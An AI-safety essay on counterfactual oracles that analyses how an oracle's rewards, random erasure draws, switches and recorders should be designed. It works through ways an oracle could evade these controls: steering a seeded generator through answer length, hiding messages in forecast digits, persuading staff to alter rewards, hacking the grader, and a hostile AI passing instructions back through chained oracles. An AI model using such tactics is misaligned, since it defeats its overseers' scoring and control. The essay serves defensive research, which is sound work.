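Setting the bonus slightly too low can lead to a much larger error in the oracle's answer than setting it slightly too high. If the variance is 4 and Alice sets the bonus at 4.01, the oracle will accept an error of at most about 0.1. If she sets it at 3.99 and the oracle can cut the chance of erasure to one in a million, it will accept an error of nearly 10. This is a reason to err on the high side if only accuracy matters, but a poor one if causing an erasure means interfering with people or machines.

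Errors in the bonus also add up when Alice asks several questions under one erasure event. If she sets the bonus 0.1 too high on each of ten questions, erasure is worth a whole point, and the oracle can put all of the permitted error into one answer.

### Dividing by the chance, or subtracting a rival's score

Decision markets handle the same difficulty differently. A company might collect forecasts of how several advertising campaigns would affect sales, then run one campaign. It can score only the forecasts for that campaign, so forecasters might try to influence the choice. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes the standard remedy, which is to choose at random, with every campaign having some chance, and divide each score by its campaign's chance of being chosen. If that chance is one in a hundred, the score is multiplied by a hundred, so the chance cancels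 out of the expected payoff.

For the oracle, the corresponding reward in an erased episode is S(F, o) / P(E | o). Its expected value is the expected score given erasure, so honesty is best whatever the variance, and no bonus is needed. But the recorder must divide by the true chance of erasure after the answer has had its effect. In a decision market the company knows that chance because it chose the rule, but Alice may not know it if the oracle's effect on the draw is unintended. If she still believes the chance is 1% and divides by that, every figure in the table grows a hundredfold and the comparison stays the same. With no bonus, honesty then earns −4 and the answer that is wrong by 5 earns −2.9. Hudson adds that very small chances require very large amounts of training data.

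Another possibility is to subtract the score of a reference forecast, a, fixed before the oracle answers. An erased episode then pays (F − a)² − (F − o)², which averages (m − a)² if the oracle is honest. The variance has dropped out. What Alice needs instead is a good guess at the answer, and with a poor guess the oracle gains by causing erasure, never by avoiding it. (The rule 2Fo − o² is the special case in which the reference forecast is always 0, which is why it paid so much for a company with a profit of 6.)

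Hudson proposes using a second predictor as the reference and rewarding each predictor for beating the other. If both know and report the true probabilities, each has an expected score of zero in every case, so neither gains by steering the decision maker towards a case that is easier to predict. In Hudson's toy-environment experiments, training on this objective could remove manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned. The theorems concern the choice between actions, but subtracting the other predictor's score would also remove the incentive to change the chance of erasure, provided that a single draw decided whether both answers were withheld.

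The main results assume that both predictors know the truth. If one of them knows less and is aware of it, it expects to lose whenever the recorder compares them, so it gains by avoiding erasure. There is no limit to the error it will accept to do so.

In economics, *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) presents scoring rules designed to keep experts truthful when they care about the decision their forecast will influence, as when a hiring committee estimates which candidates would accept an offer. Those experts have a stake in the decision before anyone scores them, whereas the oracle's interest in erasure comes entirely from the difference between the rewards Alice gives in episodes with and without erasure. She can eliminate that difference exactly only if she knows how uncertain the oracle is.

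## The random draw and the switch it controls

Alice will rarely know the exact bonus that makes the oracle indifferent to erasure, so she needs hardware that keeps the answer from affecting the chance of erasure. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe erasure as happening "with some small probability", which a physical device has to supply. In a working machine, a source would produce a random number and a fixed rule would turn it into the result of the draw, for example erasure if the last two digits are 00. A signal would then carry the result to a switch, which would keep the answer from its readers if the result was erasure.

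A random source can fail because the oracle can predict the result or because the oracle can change it. The worst case is an oracle that can do both. If the oracle's answer changes which number comes up, but the oracle doesn't know which answers lead to erasure, then every answer has the same chance of erasure as far as it can tell.

### A software generator that the oracle can steer

Most programs get their random numbers from an algorithm that starts with a number called the seed and computes a long sequence that looks random. Anyone can audit the algorithm's steps, but Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024) point out in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* that someone who discovers its initial inputs can predict its output perfectly. The oracle's answer can't change the sequence, but it may change how far along it the generator has moved when the draw takes its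 number.

Suppose that one generator serves the whole machine and moves forward one step for each character of the answer. The draw takes the next number and calls for erasure one time in 100. The oracle knows the generator's state, and it can choose among 300 acceptable wordings, all of different lengths. Each length leads to a different number, so the chance that at least one wording produces erasure is

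1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.951.

The forecast is the same in all 300 wordings. Even an oracle that can only output numbers could do this on a smaller scale, because 6, 6.0 and 6.00 are the same forecast with different lengths. With ten permitted lengths, it could raise the chance of erasure from 1% to 9.6%. With the earlier bonus of 10 and variance of 4, choosing among 300 wordings of an honest forecast raises the oracle's expected reward from 0.06 to about 5.7.

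Avoiding erasure is easier still. With two wordings to choose from, the oracle fails only if both lead to erasure, which happens one time in 10,000. An oracle that loses points whenever it is scored could therefore escape scoring almost every time.

Alice would soon notice if 95% of her answers disappeared, but she might not notice if none did. A sound 1% draw has about a 5% chance of producing no erasures in 300 episodes (0.99^300), so even 300 episodes without one would be only modest evidence of a fault. Testing the machine with sample answers wouldn't help, because she would find that answers of every length lead to erasure 1% of the time and might conclude that the fixed-chance condition held. It does hold for someone who doesn't know the generator's state, but the oracle's choices depend on what the oracle knows.

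If the draw has its own random number generator, which advances exactly once per episode, the length of the oracle's answer doesn't affect the draw. An oracle that has the seed can still predict the result.

### When the oracle can only predict the draw

In 99 episodes out of 100, such an oracle knows that people will read its answer, so it gets no reward for accuracy. A forecast that bankrupts the company gets the same reward as a correct one, so the oracle has no incentive either to cause the damage or to avoid it. Its answer depends on whatever breaks the tie, which might be a habit left over from training or a slight preference that the scoring would normally outweigh.

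In the remaining episode, the oracle knows that the recorder will score it, so it forecasts as well as it can. The recorder's files then make it look like an excellent forecaster. Alice could compare the forecasts that people read with what happened afterwards, but a counterfactual forecast can miss because people reacted to it, so bad forecasts would not stand out. She would learn more from questions whose outcome readers can't affect, such as next week's rainfall. If the oracle cannot tell the episodes apart, it should be equally accurate on these questions in read and erased episodes.

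In the Arbital essay on labelling a random subset of a system's decisions, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano requires that the learner be unable to predict the selection. There can then be no noticeable difference between the training data and the test data, he writes, so a system that behaves well on the first must behave well on the second. He would be surprised if researchers ever needed a secure cryptographic generator (one whose output nobody can feasibly predict without the seed). That is plausible for ordinary training, where a system has little to gain from working out the seed. Christiano also thinks it worth checking that an easy and nearly perfect solution exists for extreme cases. An oracle that might be far more intelligent than its operators is such a case, and a cryptographic generator is easy to use.

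Current language models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Its measure, AUROC, is roughly the probability that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested scored highest. Li and colleagues caution that their real conversations came from public sources, which may not resemble any company's traffic. They also asked the models directly, so the results don't show whether a model would notice a test unprompted.

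Those models could use clues in the text, but the oracle can't predict a coin that way, because it sees the same question in the same words however the coin will land. Being good at recognising tests would help the oracle only if Alice stopped choosing the erased episodes at random, for instance by writing special questions for them. She could use the same measure to check her own machine, by training a model to predict erasure from everything the oracle can observe. A score clearly above 0.5 would reveal a leak, while a score of 0.5 would mean only that this model hadn't found one.

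### Noise, quantum measurements and public beacons

A hardware noise source takes its numbers from a physical process, such as fluctuations in an electrical circuit, so there is no seed to steal. Kulikov, Storz and colleagues (2024) note in *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification* that someone who examined the microscopic details of a classical process closely enough could, in principle, still predict it. Alice's more practical worry is that the oracle may be able to influence the device. If long calculations warm the chip, and the noise source drifts with temperature, the oracle can shift the odds of erasure without predicting any draws. Armstrong's assumption of perfect confinement rules this out, but someone has to build a machine that satisfies the assumption.

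In standard quantum theory, no earlier fact determines the result of a suitably prepared measurement. Renner's *The freedom of choice assumption and its implications* describes a stronger result, that if experimenters can choose their measurements freely, no hidden information could improve on the theory's predictions. Even a superintelligent oracle could then do no better than assign a 1% chance to the event in a properly built 1% draw. (Armstrong had already preferred a quantum event in a 2010 proposal for controlling shutdown.) But a real device also contains ordinary electronics. Kulikov and colleagues list noise, "dead times" in which a detector registers nothing, and "dark counts" in which it registers a particle that wasn't there. Any of these can make the output less random, whether the flaw is accidental or deliberate.

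Alice can't find such flaws just by examining past draws. To certify that the draws are random, she has to certify the process that generates them. Kulikov and colleagues give the example of a book of high-quality random numbers, which may pass every statistical test but is still useless for encryption because anyone with a copy knows which numbers come next.

A Bell test can do this without trusting the inner workings of the quantum device. Two distant stations each measure one of a pair of entangled particles. Each station chooses between two measurements so late that a signal travelling at the speed of light could not reach the other station before it records its result. If the results are correlated strongly enough, nothing can have fixed them in advance. Kavuri and colleagues (*Nature*, June 2025) placed their stations about 110 metres apart and ran 15 million trials in about a minute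 to produce 512 random bits. The procedure succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts over 40 days.

The stations need random choices to generate random bits, but Kulikov and colleagues showed that these choices can be slightly imperfect. They ran 1.34 billion trials on two superconducting circuits 30 metres apart, using input bits that an adversary might guess with up to 50.75% probability. They extracted about 20 million nearly perfect bits, which no purely classical method can do from such inputs.

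Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, certified 71,313 bits of randomness from a remote quantum computer that they did not have to trust. They sent it pseudorandomly generated circuits and received results in 2.15 seconds on average, whereas the Frontier supercomputer would have needed about 100 seconds to simulate one circuit. The speed and quality of the results showed that many came from fresh quantum measurements. Their analysis covers only certain kinds of cheating by an adversary with limited computing power. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle. If such an oracle had taken over the remote computer, it might know a much faster way to simulate the circuits.

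Alice could also use a public beacon, a service that broadcasts random numbers. NIST, the US standards agency, and the University of Colorado Boulder run one called CURBy, which uses the Bell test that Kavuri and colleagues describe. NIST produces the raw data, the university processes it, and an independent service called DRAND supplies a final input after the university has committed to the data. Each party's log includes fingerprints of the others' entries, so none of them can secretly rewrite its records. Several oracles could use the same broadcast number for their draws.

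| Source | Can the oracle predict the result? | Can the oracle change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Software generator | Yes, if it learns the seed | Yes, if the answer affects how far the generator advances |
| Hardware noise | To some extent, if the device is flawed or the oracle can observe it closely | Possibly, through heat, power use or interference |
| Quantum measurement | No better than the known odds, if the device works properly | Possibly, through the electronics around the measurement |
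| Public beacon | Not before release, if the beacon is sound | Only by interfering with the beacon or with the line that brings its numbers to the box |

### Before the answer or after it

If the draw comes before the answer, the answer cannot change it. But the result exists while the oracle is still working, and it might reach the oracle through shared memory or a small difference in timing. If the draw comes afterwards, there is no result to leak, but the answer may affect the draw, as it did in the character-counting example.

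Physicists have a definition of free choice that helps to separate these problems. Colbeck and Renner (2013), in *A short note on the concept of free choice*, call a choice free if it is correlated only with things it could have caused. In the notation of *The completeness of quantum theory for predicting measurement outcomes* (2012), a choice A is free if

P(A, Γ_A) = P(A) × P(Γ_A),

where Γ_A stands for everything that does not lie in A's causal future. If Alice makes the draw after the answer, the answer belongs to Γ_A. A free draw must then be independent of it, which gives the fixed-chance condition. If she makes the draw first, the answer lies in its causal future, and the draw counts as free even if the oracle knows the result. Freedom in this sense therefore does not rule out a leak. Nor does it prevent the draw from affecting the company, as the coin did when it also decided the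 loan, so Alice should use the result only for erasure.

Colbeck and Renner explain that requiring a choice to be independent only of its causal past would not be enough, because two experimenters' choices could then always match and still count as free. Similarly, an oracle running its own copy of the software generator used for the draw could match its answers to the result without any signal passing between them. Colbeck and Renner's definition excludes this case because the seed existed before the draw and determines its result.

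One way to avoid both timing problems is to lock the answer before the draw and fix the time of the draw in advance. For example, the oracle might have to finish by 11:55. The machine then copies the answer into memory that nobody can rewrite, disconnects the oracle, and waits for a beacon's noon pulse. Alice should name the pulse beforehand. If she used the first pulse after the oracle finished, an oracle that could predict any of the pulses could work longer to get one that suited it. A missed deadline must not cancel the draw, or an oracle that loses points when scored would always be late. The machine could instead enter a default forecast, such as last year's profit, and score that.

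The locked answer also has to stay private. Kavuri and colleagues publish a hash of their raw data, a short fingerprint that would reveal any later alteration. If Alice published a hash of the answer before the draw, it would leak some information about the answer even in erased episodes. An oracle with 300 ways to word its answer could choose among roughly 300 fingerprints, enough for a message of about eight bits. Alice can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the answer before computing the hash, or by publishing nothing until the recorder has finished.

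Distance can help too, as it does in a Bell test. Light takes about 0.37 microseconds to travel 110 metres, so if a device that far away makes the draw within 0.37 microseconds of the moment the machine locks the answer, no signal can pass between the two events. But the oracle may have settled on its answer several minutes earlier, and its activity since then has had enough time to affect the device.

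Alice can also combine an early draw with a late one. Before she asks her question, a sealed device picks a random number a from 0 to 99. After the machine has locked the answer, a second device picks b from the same range, and the answer is erased if a + b is divisible by 100. If a is 37, for example, b must be 63. Even if the answer influences b, the chance of erasure stays at 1% as long as a remains secret, because each value of b has exactly one matching value of a. The arrangement fails only if the oracle learns something about a and can also predict or influence b.

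### Draws by hand and by accident

If Alice chose which answers to withhold herself, she would probably withhold the ones she needed least, and the oracle could often tell from a question how urgently she needed the answer. It would then be almost sure that people would read the answers where accuracy matters most. If she decided after glimpsing an answer, or even after seeing how long it was, the oracle could also influence her decision.

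Accidents such as power cuts affect much more than the oracle, which makes them poor erasure events even if they seem more impartial. Suppose a power cut is the erasure event and also reduces a company's profit from 6 to 1. An honest oracle forecasts 1, but people read that forecast only when there is no cut and the profit is 6. The coin that also decided the loan caused the same mismatch. A power cut may also disable the recorder, and an oracle that uses a lot of electricity might be able to cause a cut.

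A random draw avoids these connections, but making erasure too rare creates another problem. In a comment under Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), Christiano warned that conditioning on extremely unlikely events can produce strange beliefs. For example, an oracle might give a one-in-a-million probability to the hypothesis that it is in a simulated test where every answer goes unread. If the ordinary draw erases one answer in 100, conditioning on erasure raises the probability of that hypothesis to only 0.01%. If it erases one in a billion, the probability rises to 99.9%. Since the oracle chooses its answer as if erasure had happened, it would then forecast the company's profit in the simulation.

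### From the draw to the switch

The certificates for quantum randomness do not cover every step Alice relies on. Kavuri and colleagues assume that their recording devices are faithful and secure and that nothing alters the results after they are recorded. Kulikov and colleagues also have to trust the devices that supply their random inputs and digitise their results. Even if these assumptions hold, the certificate covers only the random bits, not whether Alice's box received them, applied the right rule to them or moved the switch.

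Alice also has to decide what her box should do if no number arrives. Kavuri and colleagues' procedure failed in 20 of its 7,454 attempts, mostly because of software errors in the devices that recorded detection times. If the box treated each failure as an erasure, a nominal 1% chance of erasure would become about 1.27%, and faults would cause about a fifth of all erasures. An oracle that benefited from erasure would then have a reason to interfere with the connection. Waiting for the next number keeps the chance at 1%, as long as nobody can look at a number and then suppress it.

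Even if the draw works perfectly, the switch may fail. Suppose it fails to block the answer in one of every 1,000 episodes in which the draw selects erasure. People then read an answer that the recorder will score. If a company's profit has variance 1, a message that persuaded a reader to make the profit match the forecast exactly would raise the expected squared-error score from −1 to 0. Averaged over all episodes in which the draw selects erasure, the gain is 0.001 points. Hiding the message in the forecast's digits after the third decimal place lowers the score by less than 0.000001, so even this rare fault would make the expected gain more than a thousand times the loss.

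Alice could have the switch, instead of the draw, trigger the recorder to score an answer. The recorder would then score only answers that the switch had actually blocked. But this would give the oracle a new way to affect its chance of being scored. If it wrote an answer so long that the display crashed, and the machine counted the crash as a block, the oracle would have caused its own erasure.

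It is safer for the recorder to score an answer only if the draw called for erasure and the switch confirms that it blocked the answer. In every other case the reward is 0. The oracle can then use the switch only to make scoring less likely, and it has no reason to do so if Alice sets the bonus at or above the variance. A large bonus is also less risky under this rule, because the oracle cannot get an answer scored by tampering with the switch alone.

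The switch could have a single moving contact that connects the stored answer to either the screen or the recorder, and to neither when the power is off. A broken wire would then leave the answer unread and unscored. But the switch blocks only the line that runs through it. If the machine also writes every answer to an error log, a technician who opens the log during an erased episode will see an answer that the recorder is about to score.

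## Recording the outcome and delivering the reward

After the switch sends the answer to the right place, the recorder takes over. Armstrong and O'Rourke say their safety claim holds as long as the automated system that checks the answer is not vulnerable to manipulation. They specify what that system must do in each kind of episode, but building it to resist manipulation is a separate problem.

### Closing a read episode before anyone reads

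In a read episode, the recorder only has to enter a reward of 0, close the episode and release the answer to the screen, in that order. Because the episode closes before anyone reads the answer, the oracle gets no reward for persuading people to free it.

If Alice read the answer before the recorder entered the reward, the answer could persuade her to type in a different number, keep the episode open, or mark it as erased so that the recorder scored it. She could do any of these without letting the oracle out. If a message hidden in the forecast's last digits had one chance in a thousand of getting a technician to enter 100 instead of 0, it would raise the expected reward by about 0.1 points and barely reduce the forecast's accuracy.

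A cap on the reward register can't replace the order of steps. Under the plain squared-error score, a perfect forecast scores 0, so if the register could not hold a number above 0, even a completely persuaded reader could not enter anything better. But this cap conflicts with the bonus that makes the oracle indifferent to erasure. If F has variance 4 and Alice adds a bonus of 4, a perfect forecast in an erased episode scores 4, so the register has to allow 4, and a reader could enter 4 in a read episode too. Giving −4 in read episodes instead of adding the bonus leaves the same gap of 4, because the register still has to allow 0 for a perfect forecast.

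The order also has to hold if the recorder fails. If the recorder crashes after the answer appears but before it enters the reward, somebody who has read the answer will decide how to repair the record. The screen should get the answer only after the recorder confirms that the episode is closed, and without that confirmation nobody should read anything. The entry also has to be final. If staff can correct old rewards, even to fix bookkeeping errors, an answer could still influence its own reward after someone has read it.

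### Entering zero or skipping the update

When the oracle is a system in training, developers can either record a reward of 0 for a read episode or leave the episode out of training. Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula assigns the reward of 0, while their experiment with the 26 companies and the scheme that Arbital describes leave read episodes out.

For an agent that already maximises expected reward, the two are equivalent, because a constant doesn't affect its choice. For a system that is still learning, it depends on how the training procedure uses the number. In ordinary supervised training, an error of zero produces no adjustment, which is the same as skipping the episode. But an outcome of zero can distort the forecasts. If somebody entered 0 as the company's profit in every read episode, a network trained on all episodes would learn to forecast 0.06 for a company that makes 6.

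Trial-and-error training has a subtler problem. Some methods compare each reward with the recent average, so a 0 looks good when scores are negative. This adds noise but does no harm on average, because it strengthens every answer in proportion to how often the system gives it, and the effects cancel. A cruder learner, which repeats whichever answer has earned the most so far, could keep giving an absurd forecast. It might forecast a profit of 500, get 0 because people read the answer, and then prefer 500 to an honest forecast of 6 that earned −1 in an erased episode. With a 1% chance of erasure, it would repeat the forecast of 500 about 100 times before the recorder scored it.

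Skipping the update avoids these problems only if developers also leave the episode out of later training. If they gather all their old episodes into a new training set, any answer that someone read will be scored against an outcome it helped to produce. Successive versions of the oracle then approach the self-fulfilling forecast, as two oracles do when each allows for the other's published answer.

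Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask an oracle, and the entries and comments cover many practical details. Paul Christiano suggested there that developers could perhaps train on all the data, since they judge each candidate model on data collected while other models were answering. He accepted that this procedure converges on forecasts that remain correct after people read them, and asked why that would be bad. His argument about motive is good, because no candidate gains by influencing data that already exist. But the forecast no longer describes the world in which nobody reads it, and the procedure does not favour a harmless self-fulfilling forecast over a ruinous one, such as the near-certain bank run.

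Ending the reward with the episode also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a model that ignores later episodes. In the comments under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Ofer described a procedure that considers one episode at a time, scrambling all the model's parameters if it fails and leaving them unchanged if it succeeds. After a long enough run, this should produce a model that succeeds in every future episode, perhaps by acting now to make later questions easier. Christiano replied that this procedure optimises total performance, and that most algorithms in use converge, at least roughly, to optimising the reward within each episode. Ofer agreed about gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its error, but thought the problem could still arise with evolutionary algorithms.

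### What can go wrong in an erased episode

The recorder first stores o, and the risk depends on what kind of answer o is. A profit forecast can be a fixed-length number, which the recorder copies into memory and later uses in a subtraction. Text of any length needs software to open it and compare it with something, and the oracle chooses what that software processes.

The extreme case is an answer that the recorder runs. James Miller's entry in Armstrong's contest asked for a program that predicts how long mice with various cancers will live under various treatments. After an erasure, the recorder would run the program and score it for accuracy and shortness. Miller rewarded shortness to stop the oracle from submitting itself as the program. But even a short program would run inside the system that scores it, unless Alice moved it to a separate machine. Mathematical proofs are safer, since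 a checker only has to verify each step. Still, an entrant in *Contest* who asked for proofs warned that the oracle might exploit bugs in the checking software, and suggested using several checkers.

Next, the recorder takes the outcome from a source fixed in advance. Armstrong's sample question is what Google's stock price will be next month, and the forecast is scored by the squared difference between it and the actual price. Alice still has to specify the exchange, the day and the hour, and what happens if the company splits its shares. For other questions, somebody has to create the source. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if people test the treatment after an erasure. Alice must therefore be prepared to pay for a trial even though she will never see the oracle's forecast of its result.

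The oracle's answer must stay sealed in a protected system until it is time to compute the score. Wei Dai calls this requirement independent labelling in the post on online supervised learning. People may look at the question to produce the value of F, but not at the answer. A simple way to enforce this is to have the recorder write f into permanent memory before it opens o.

If the source is altered or misread, f will differ from F. Gaps in the record cause a different error, because the oracle learns to forecast only the outcomes that get recorded. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of making 6 and a 10% chance of a flood that costs it 20 and destroys the recorder. The expected profit is 3.4, but the oracle is scored only in years without a flood, so its best forecast is 6. Wei Dai noticed this problem in his own entries to Armstrong's contest, which used oracles to predict crimes and disasters.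 An oracle could not predict any event severe enough to disable it or its feedback mechanism, so it might give a false sense of security.

One participant in *Contest* proposed delivering the reward in two steps. The recorder first rewards the oracle as if the attack had happened, then corrects the reward if it still can. For example, if the oracle gives an attack probability o, the recorder immediately delivers a reward of −(1 − o)². If the period passes without an attack, it adds (1 − o)² − o², which brings the total to −o². If an attack destroys the recorder, the first reward stands, which is the correct score for that case.

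The reply in the thread was that this might work for an oracle directly programmed to care about its reward signal. A trained oracle learns only when its training machinery survives, so training would still teach it not to predict successful attacks. But it might predict failed attacks, and people could treat those predictions as a warning.

Computing S(f, o) is the easiest step, since the squared-error score needs only a subtraction and a multiplication. The result then has to reach the training process. If the oracle can overwrite the reward on the way, a sound source, a correct f and correct arithmetic don't help. A cap on the register limits the gain, but with variance 1 and no bonus, an oracle that replaced its honest expected score of −1 with 0 would still gain one point per erased episode, far more than it would lose by sending a hidden message.

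### How much a simple scorer protects

Wei Dai originally argued in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that the oracle can't tamper with its reward if the only system that sees its answer is a simple scorer, which is secure because it does nothing but compute a distance between two values. Alex Turner objected in the comments that a physical machine computes the score, rather than some abstract standard of correctness, and that the oracle's output can affect that machine. Trying to make the machine very hard to hack runs into the same problems as confining the AI, because the designers are still running a system that looks for ways to hurt them.

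The objection is serious because the counterfactual oracle was supposed to remove the motive for manipulation. If the recorder has to withstand a superintelligence, the design has moved the problem from protecting the reader to protecting the recorder. Alice also can't check for tampering by reading the stored answer, because no one is allowed to read it after an erasure. A compromised recorder might show her only a series of excellent scores.

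She can still check parts of it. After the recorder has finished, she can compare f with other records of F without opening o. A second machine could recompute the score from a sealed copy of the answer and report only whether the two results agree. These checks would detect a faulty recorder, but an oracle that could corrupt one machine might corrupt both.

Wei Dai asked Turner whether the risk would at least be much smaller if the output sat in a memory buffer, the label came from an independent process and the scorer used a simple distance. That seems right for some questions. For Google's stock price, the scorer handles two numbers of fixed length, so the answer contains no program to run or text for software to interpret. The weakest part is the recorder's copy of the price. Because many people hold copies of a public price, the recorder could take three independent feeds and use the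 middle value, so that a single altered feed could not push f outside the range of the other two. That leaves very little to attack except the hardware, but a hardware attack remains possible, so Turner's objection still stands against an arbitrarily intelligent oracle.

Questions that need human judgment are much harder to score. One participant in *Contest* wanted to ask about the importance of coffee to the US economy. The suggested method was to ask the oracle for an essay. In an erased episode, an expert would write the best essay possible, and the oracle would be scored on how similar its essay was to the expert's. If similarity were measured simply by counting shared words, "Coffee matters greatly to the American economy" and "Coffee hardly matters to the American economy" would be rated a close match despite their opposite meanings, because they share six of their seven words.

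A language model could tell the two apart, but it would have to process text that the oracle had chosen. Wei Dai's entry in Armstrong's contest asked an oracle to predict the best future posts on the AI Alignment Forum and scored its answer with a machine-learning model of similarity. He warned that the answer might attack that model, in which case people might need a simpler measure. A simpler measure would be harder to attack but worse at recognising a good answer.

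Alice can keep the scorer simple by asking for a number instead of an essay. For example, she could ask what mark out of 100 a panel of economists will give to the claim that coffee is important. The scorer then compares two numbers again, and the economists' judgment determines f, but Alice has to trust the people who enter the mark.

A simple scorer does not help if the oracle can influence the label. Evan Hubinger proposed in the contest that, after an erasure, a person should answer the question while consulting the oracle on other sub-questions. An automated measure would then compare the person's answer with the oracle's. A commenter in *Contest* pointed out that the oracle could answer every question with a convincing argument for returning that same argument. If the person returned it, the two texts would match, and even a perfectly secure distance measure would give the oracle the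 maximum score.

Christiano gave Turner a different answer under Wei Dai's post. He wrote that gradient descent won't optimise for hacking the grader, so the problem belongs with inner alignment, the question of whether training produces a system that pursues the goal it was trained on. Wei Dai elaborated by comparing a model whose goal is to minimise the actual distance between its output and the label with one whose goal is to minimise the number the grading machine produces. The two behave identically in every training episode without tampering, so the developers can't tell from the scores which one they have.

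He then realised that even the first model could be dangerous, because it could reduce the actual distance by changing the label. Such an oracle would leave the recorder alone and try to move Google's stock price to match its forecast. He concluded that the designers want a model that minimises the distance while acting as if it had no influence on the label, even if it does. He called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent", doubted that training would easily produce one, and added a note to his post saying he had changed his mind about the simple scorer.

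Christiano's point makes it less likely that training will actively teach an oracle to tamper. But as he acknowledged, an oracle that gives itself a perfect score by hacking the grader will stop being updated. Training would therefore not correct the tampering once it succeeded.

### When another AI controls the record

An AI other than the oracle could also threaten the record. A participant in Armstrong's contest who wrote as cousin_it proposed that, if an erasure happened, people should wait a week and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves. The oracle would have to predict that message, which might contain scientific papers or the locations of disasters. He warned that a hostile AI that arose after the erasure could write the message instead.

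In that case the oracle and the recorder may both work perfectly. The hostile AI's message is the value of F, the recorder copies it correctly into f, and the oracle earns its score by forecasting it accurately. All four conditions hold, but in the other 99% of episodes, people read a message written by a hostile AI that does not yet exist in their world.

The danger can also come from much further in the future. If people in the erased world keep using oracles, next week's message can include an oracle's prediction of the following week's message, and so on. A hostile AI that arises decades from now could then pass instructions back one week at a time, which Cousin_it called a bucket brigade.

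Wei Dai pointed out that the hostile AI would have to give something up in its own world to gain something in another, since nobody in its own world reads the oracle's answer. He compared this to counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which a coin has landed tails and a stranger asks you for $100. The stranger would have given you $10,000 if it had landed heads, but only if he had predicted that you would pay on tails. Decision theories differ on whether you should pay. However, an AI that already controls the record might need very little effort to write a message, so any reluctance to make this sacrifice is weak protection.

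Wei Dai's list of unsolved problems includes the related danger that the oracle may expect a hostile agent, such as an unaligned AI or an unfriendly government, to take control of its training data or reward signal. The oracle might then write an answer that benefits this agent at its users' expense. (He also considers an oracle that believes it is in a simulation whose operators will change the signal at some point.) This breaks the honest-record condition and gives the oracle itself a motive to manipulate its readers. Suppose that after an erasure there is a one-in-10,000 chance that a hostile AI will seize the recorder before it delivers the reward, and that this AI would award 1,000 points for an answer that helped it. The oracle would gain 0.1 points in expectation from hiding a message in its answer that lowered its score by a millionth of a point. With a variance of 1 and a register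 capped at 0, the expected gain would fall to 0.0001, still a hundred times the loss.

A shorter wait reduces both dangers. The recorder is exposed for a year if the question is about next year's profit, but only for a day if it is about tomorrow's stock price. Smaller answers also help. A stock price below $1,000, given to the nearest cent, can carry less than 17 bits, whereas cousin_it imagined that an oracle with no size limit might return the whole internet. When another participant worried that an AI might write some of the forum posts in Wei Dai's proposal, he suggested predicting a private forum within a research team instead.

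Cousin_it considered using only short-range oracles and never running one within the prediction range of another, but he saw that this would require worldwide coordination and that people would be tempted to make exceptions. The discussion in *Contest* led to a less demanding rule. Whenever an oracle that predicts N days ahead has an erasure, its owners stop using oracles for N days and compensate their clients from an insurance fund. The message they write at the end of the N days then contains no later oracle's answer, which breaks the bucket brigade. The rule doesn't protect against a hostile AI that arises within those N days, and it doesn't bind other oracle owners.

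Cousin_it concluded that people should never use oracles with long answers. Wei Dai thought this too categorical, because such an oracle might still sometimes be the best option. The case for using an oracle is much stronger when it predicts tomorrow's stock price than when it predicts a long message from next year, because a hostile AI could write that message without tampering with the recorder.

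## People who know that an answer was withheld

Erasure hides the oracle's forecast from Alice, but she still knows it exists, because she asked the question and the screen stayed blank. Only the recorder may use the forecast, and it scores the forecast against what happens, including what Alice does next. The oracle therefore also has to predict how she will react to the blank screen.

She might carry on without a forecast, ask again, or get the stored answer out of the machine. The table shows the oracle's best forecast in each case for Armstrong's company, which makes 6 if nobody reads a forecast and 4.2 plus 60% of any forecast that people do read. The chance of erasure is 1%. (Apart from the company's own rule, the figures in this section are not in the literature. They come from ordinary arithmetic.)

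| What Alice does after an erasure | Can the withheld answer change the profit? | Oracle's best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on as if she had never asked | No | 6 |
| Pays an analyst, and investors read the analyst's forecast of 6 | No | 7.8 |
| Asks a second oracle, once | No | 7.78 |
| Keeps asking until she gets an answer | No | 10.5 |
| Always opens the stored answer | Yes | 10.5 |

### Carrying on without an answer

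If Alice notices that an answer is missing and pays an analyst to fill the gap, the company earns 7.8 instead of 6. The oracle forecasts 7.8 because it is predicting the profit in a world where Alice responds this way. The erasure changes the profit, but by the same amount whatever the oracle wrote. The isolation condition therefore holds, and the oracle has nothing to gain from a misleading answer.

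Some questions work only if people know about the erasure. In the announcement of his contest, Armstrong imagines donors who want to choose among a million AI safety projects. They commit in advance that, if they don't see the oracle's answer, they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare the results. They then ask the oracle to predict which team would outperform the others most consistently. If nobody knew about the erasure, nobody would fund the random teams, and the recorder would have no results to score the answer against. Armstrong suggested that entrants specify what the oracle's users would do after an erasure, and in this example that plan is part of the question.

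But Alice must learn nothing beyond the fact of the erasure. Suppose she asks for the company's profit in each quarter of the year, with one erasure event covering all four forecasts, and the recorder displays each squared-error score immediately. If the first quarter's profit was 7 and the score was −1, the forecast must have been 6 or 8. People could act on that with three quarters still to go. The recorder should therefore show no scores until the last outcome is known.

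### Getting the stored answer out

If somebody reads the stored answer before the outcome is settled, the isolation condition fails outright. An oracle that expected this to happen after every erasure would announce 10.5. If it expected people to recover the answer after one erasure in ten, its best plain forecast would be about 6.08. If it expected them to recover it after nine in ten, that forecast would be about 8.66.

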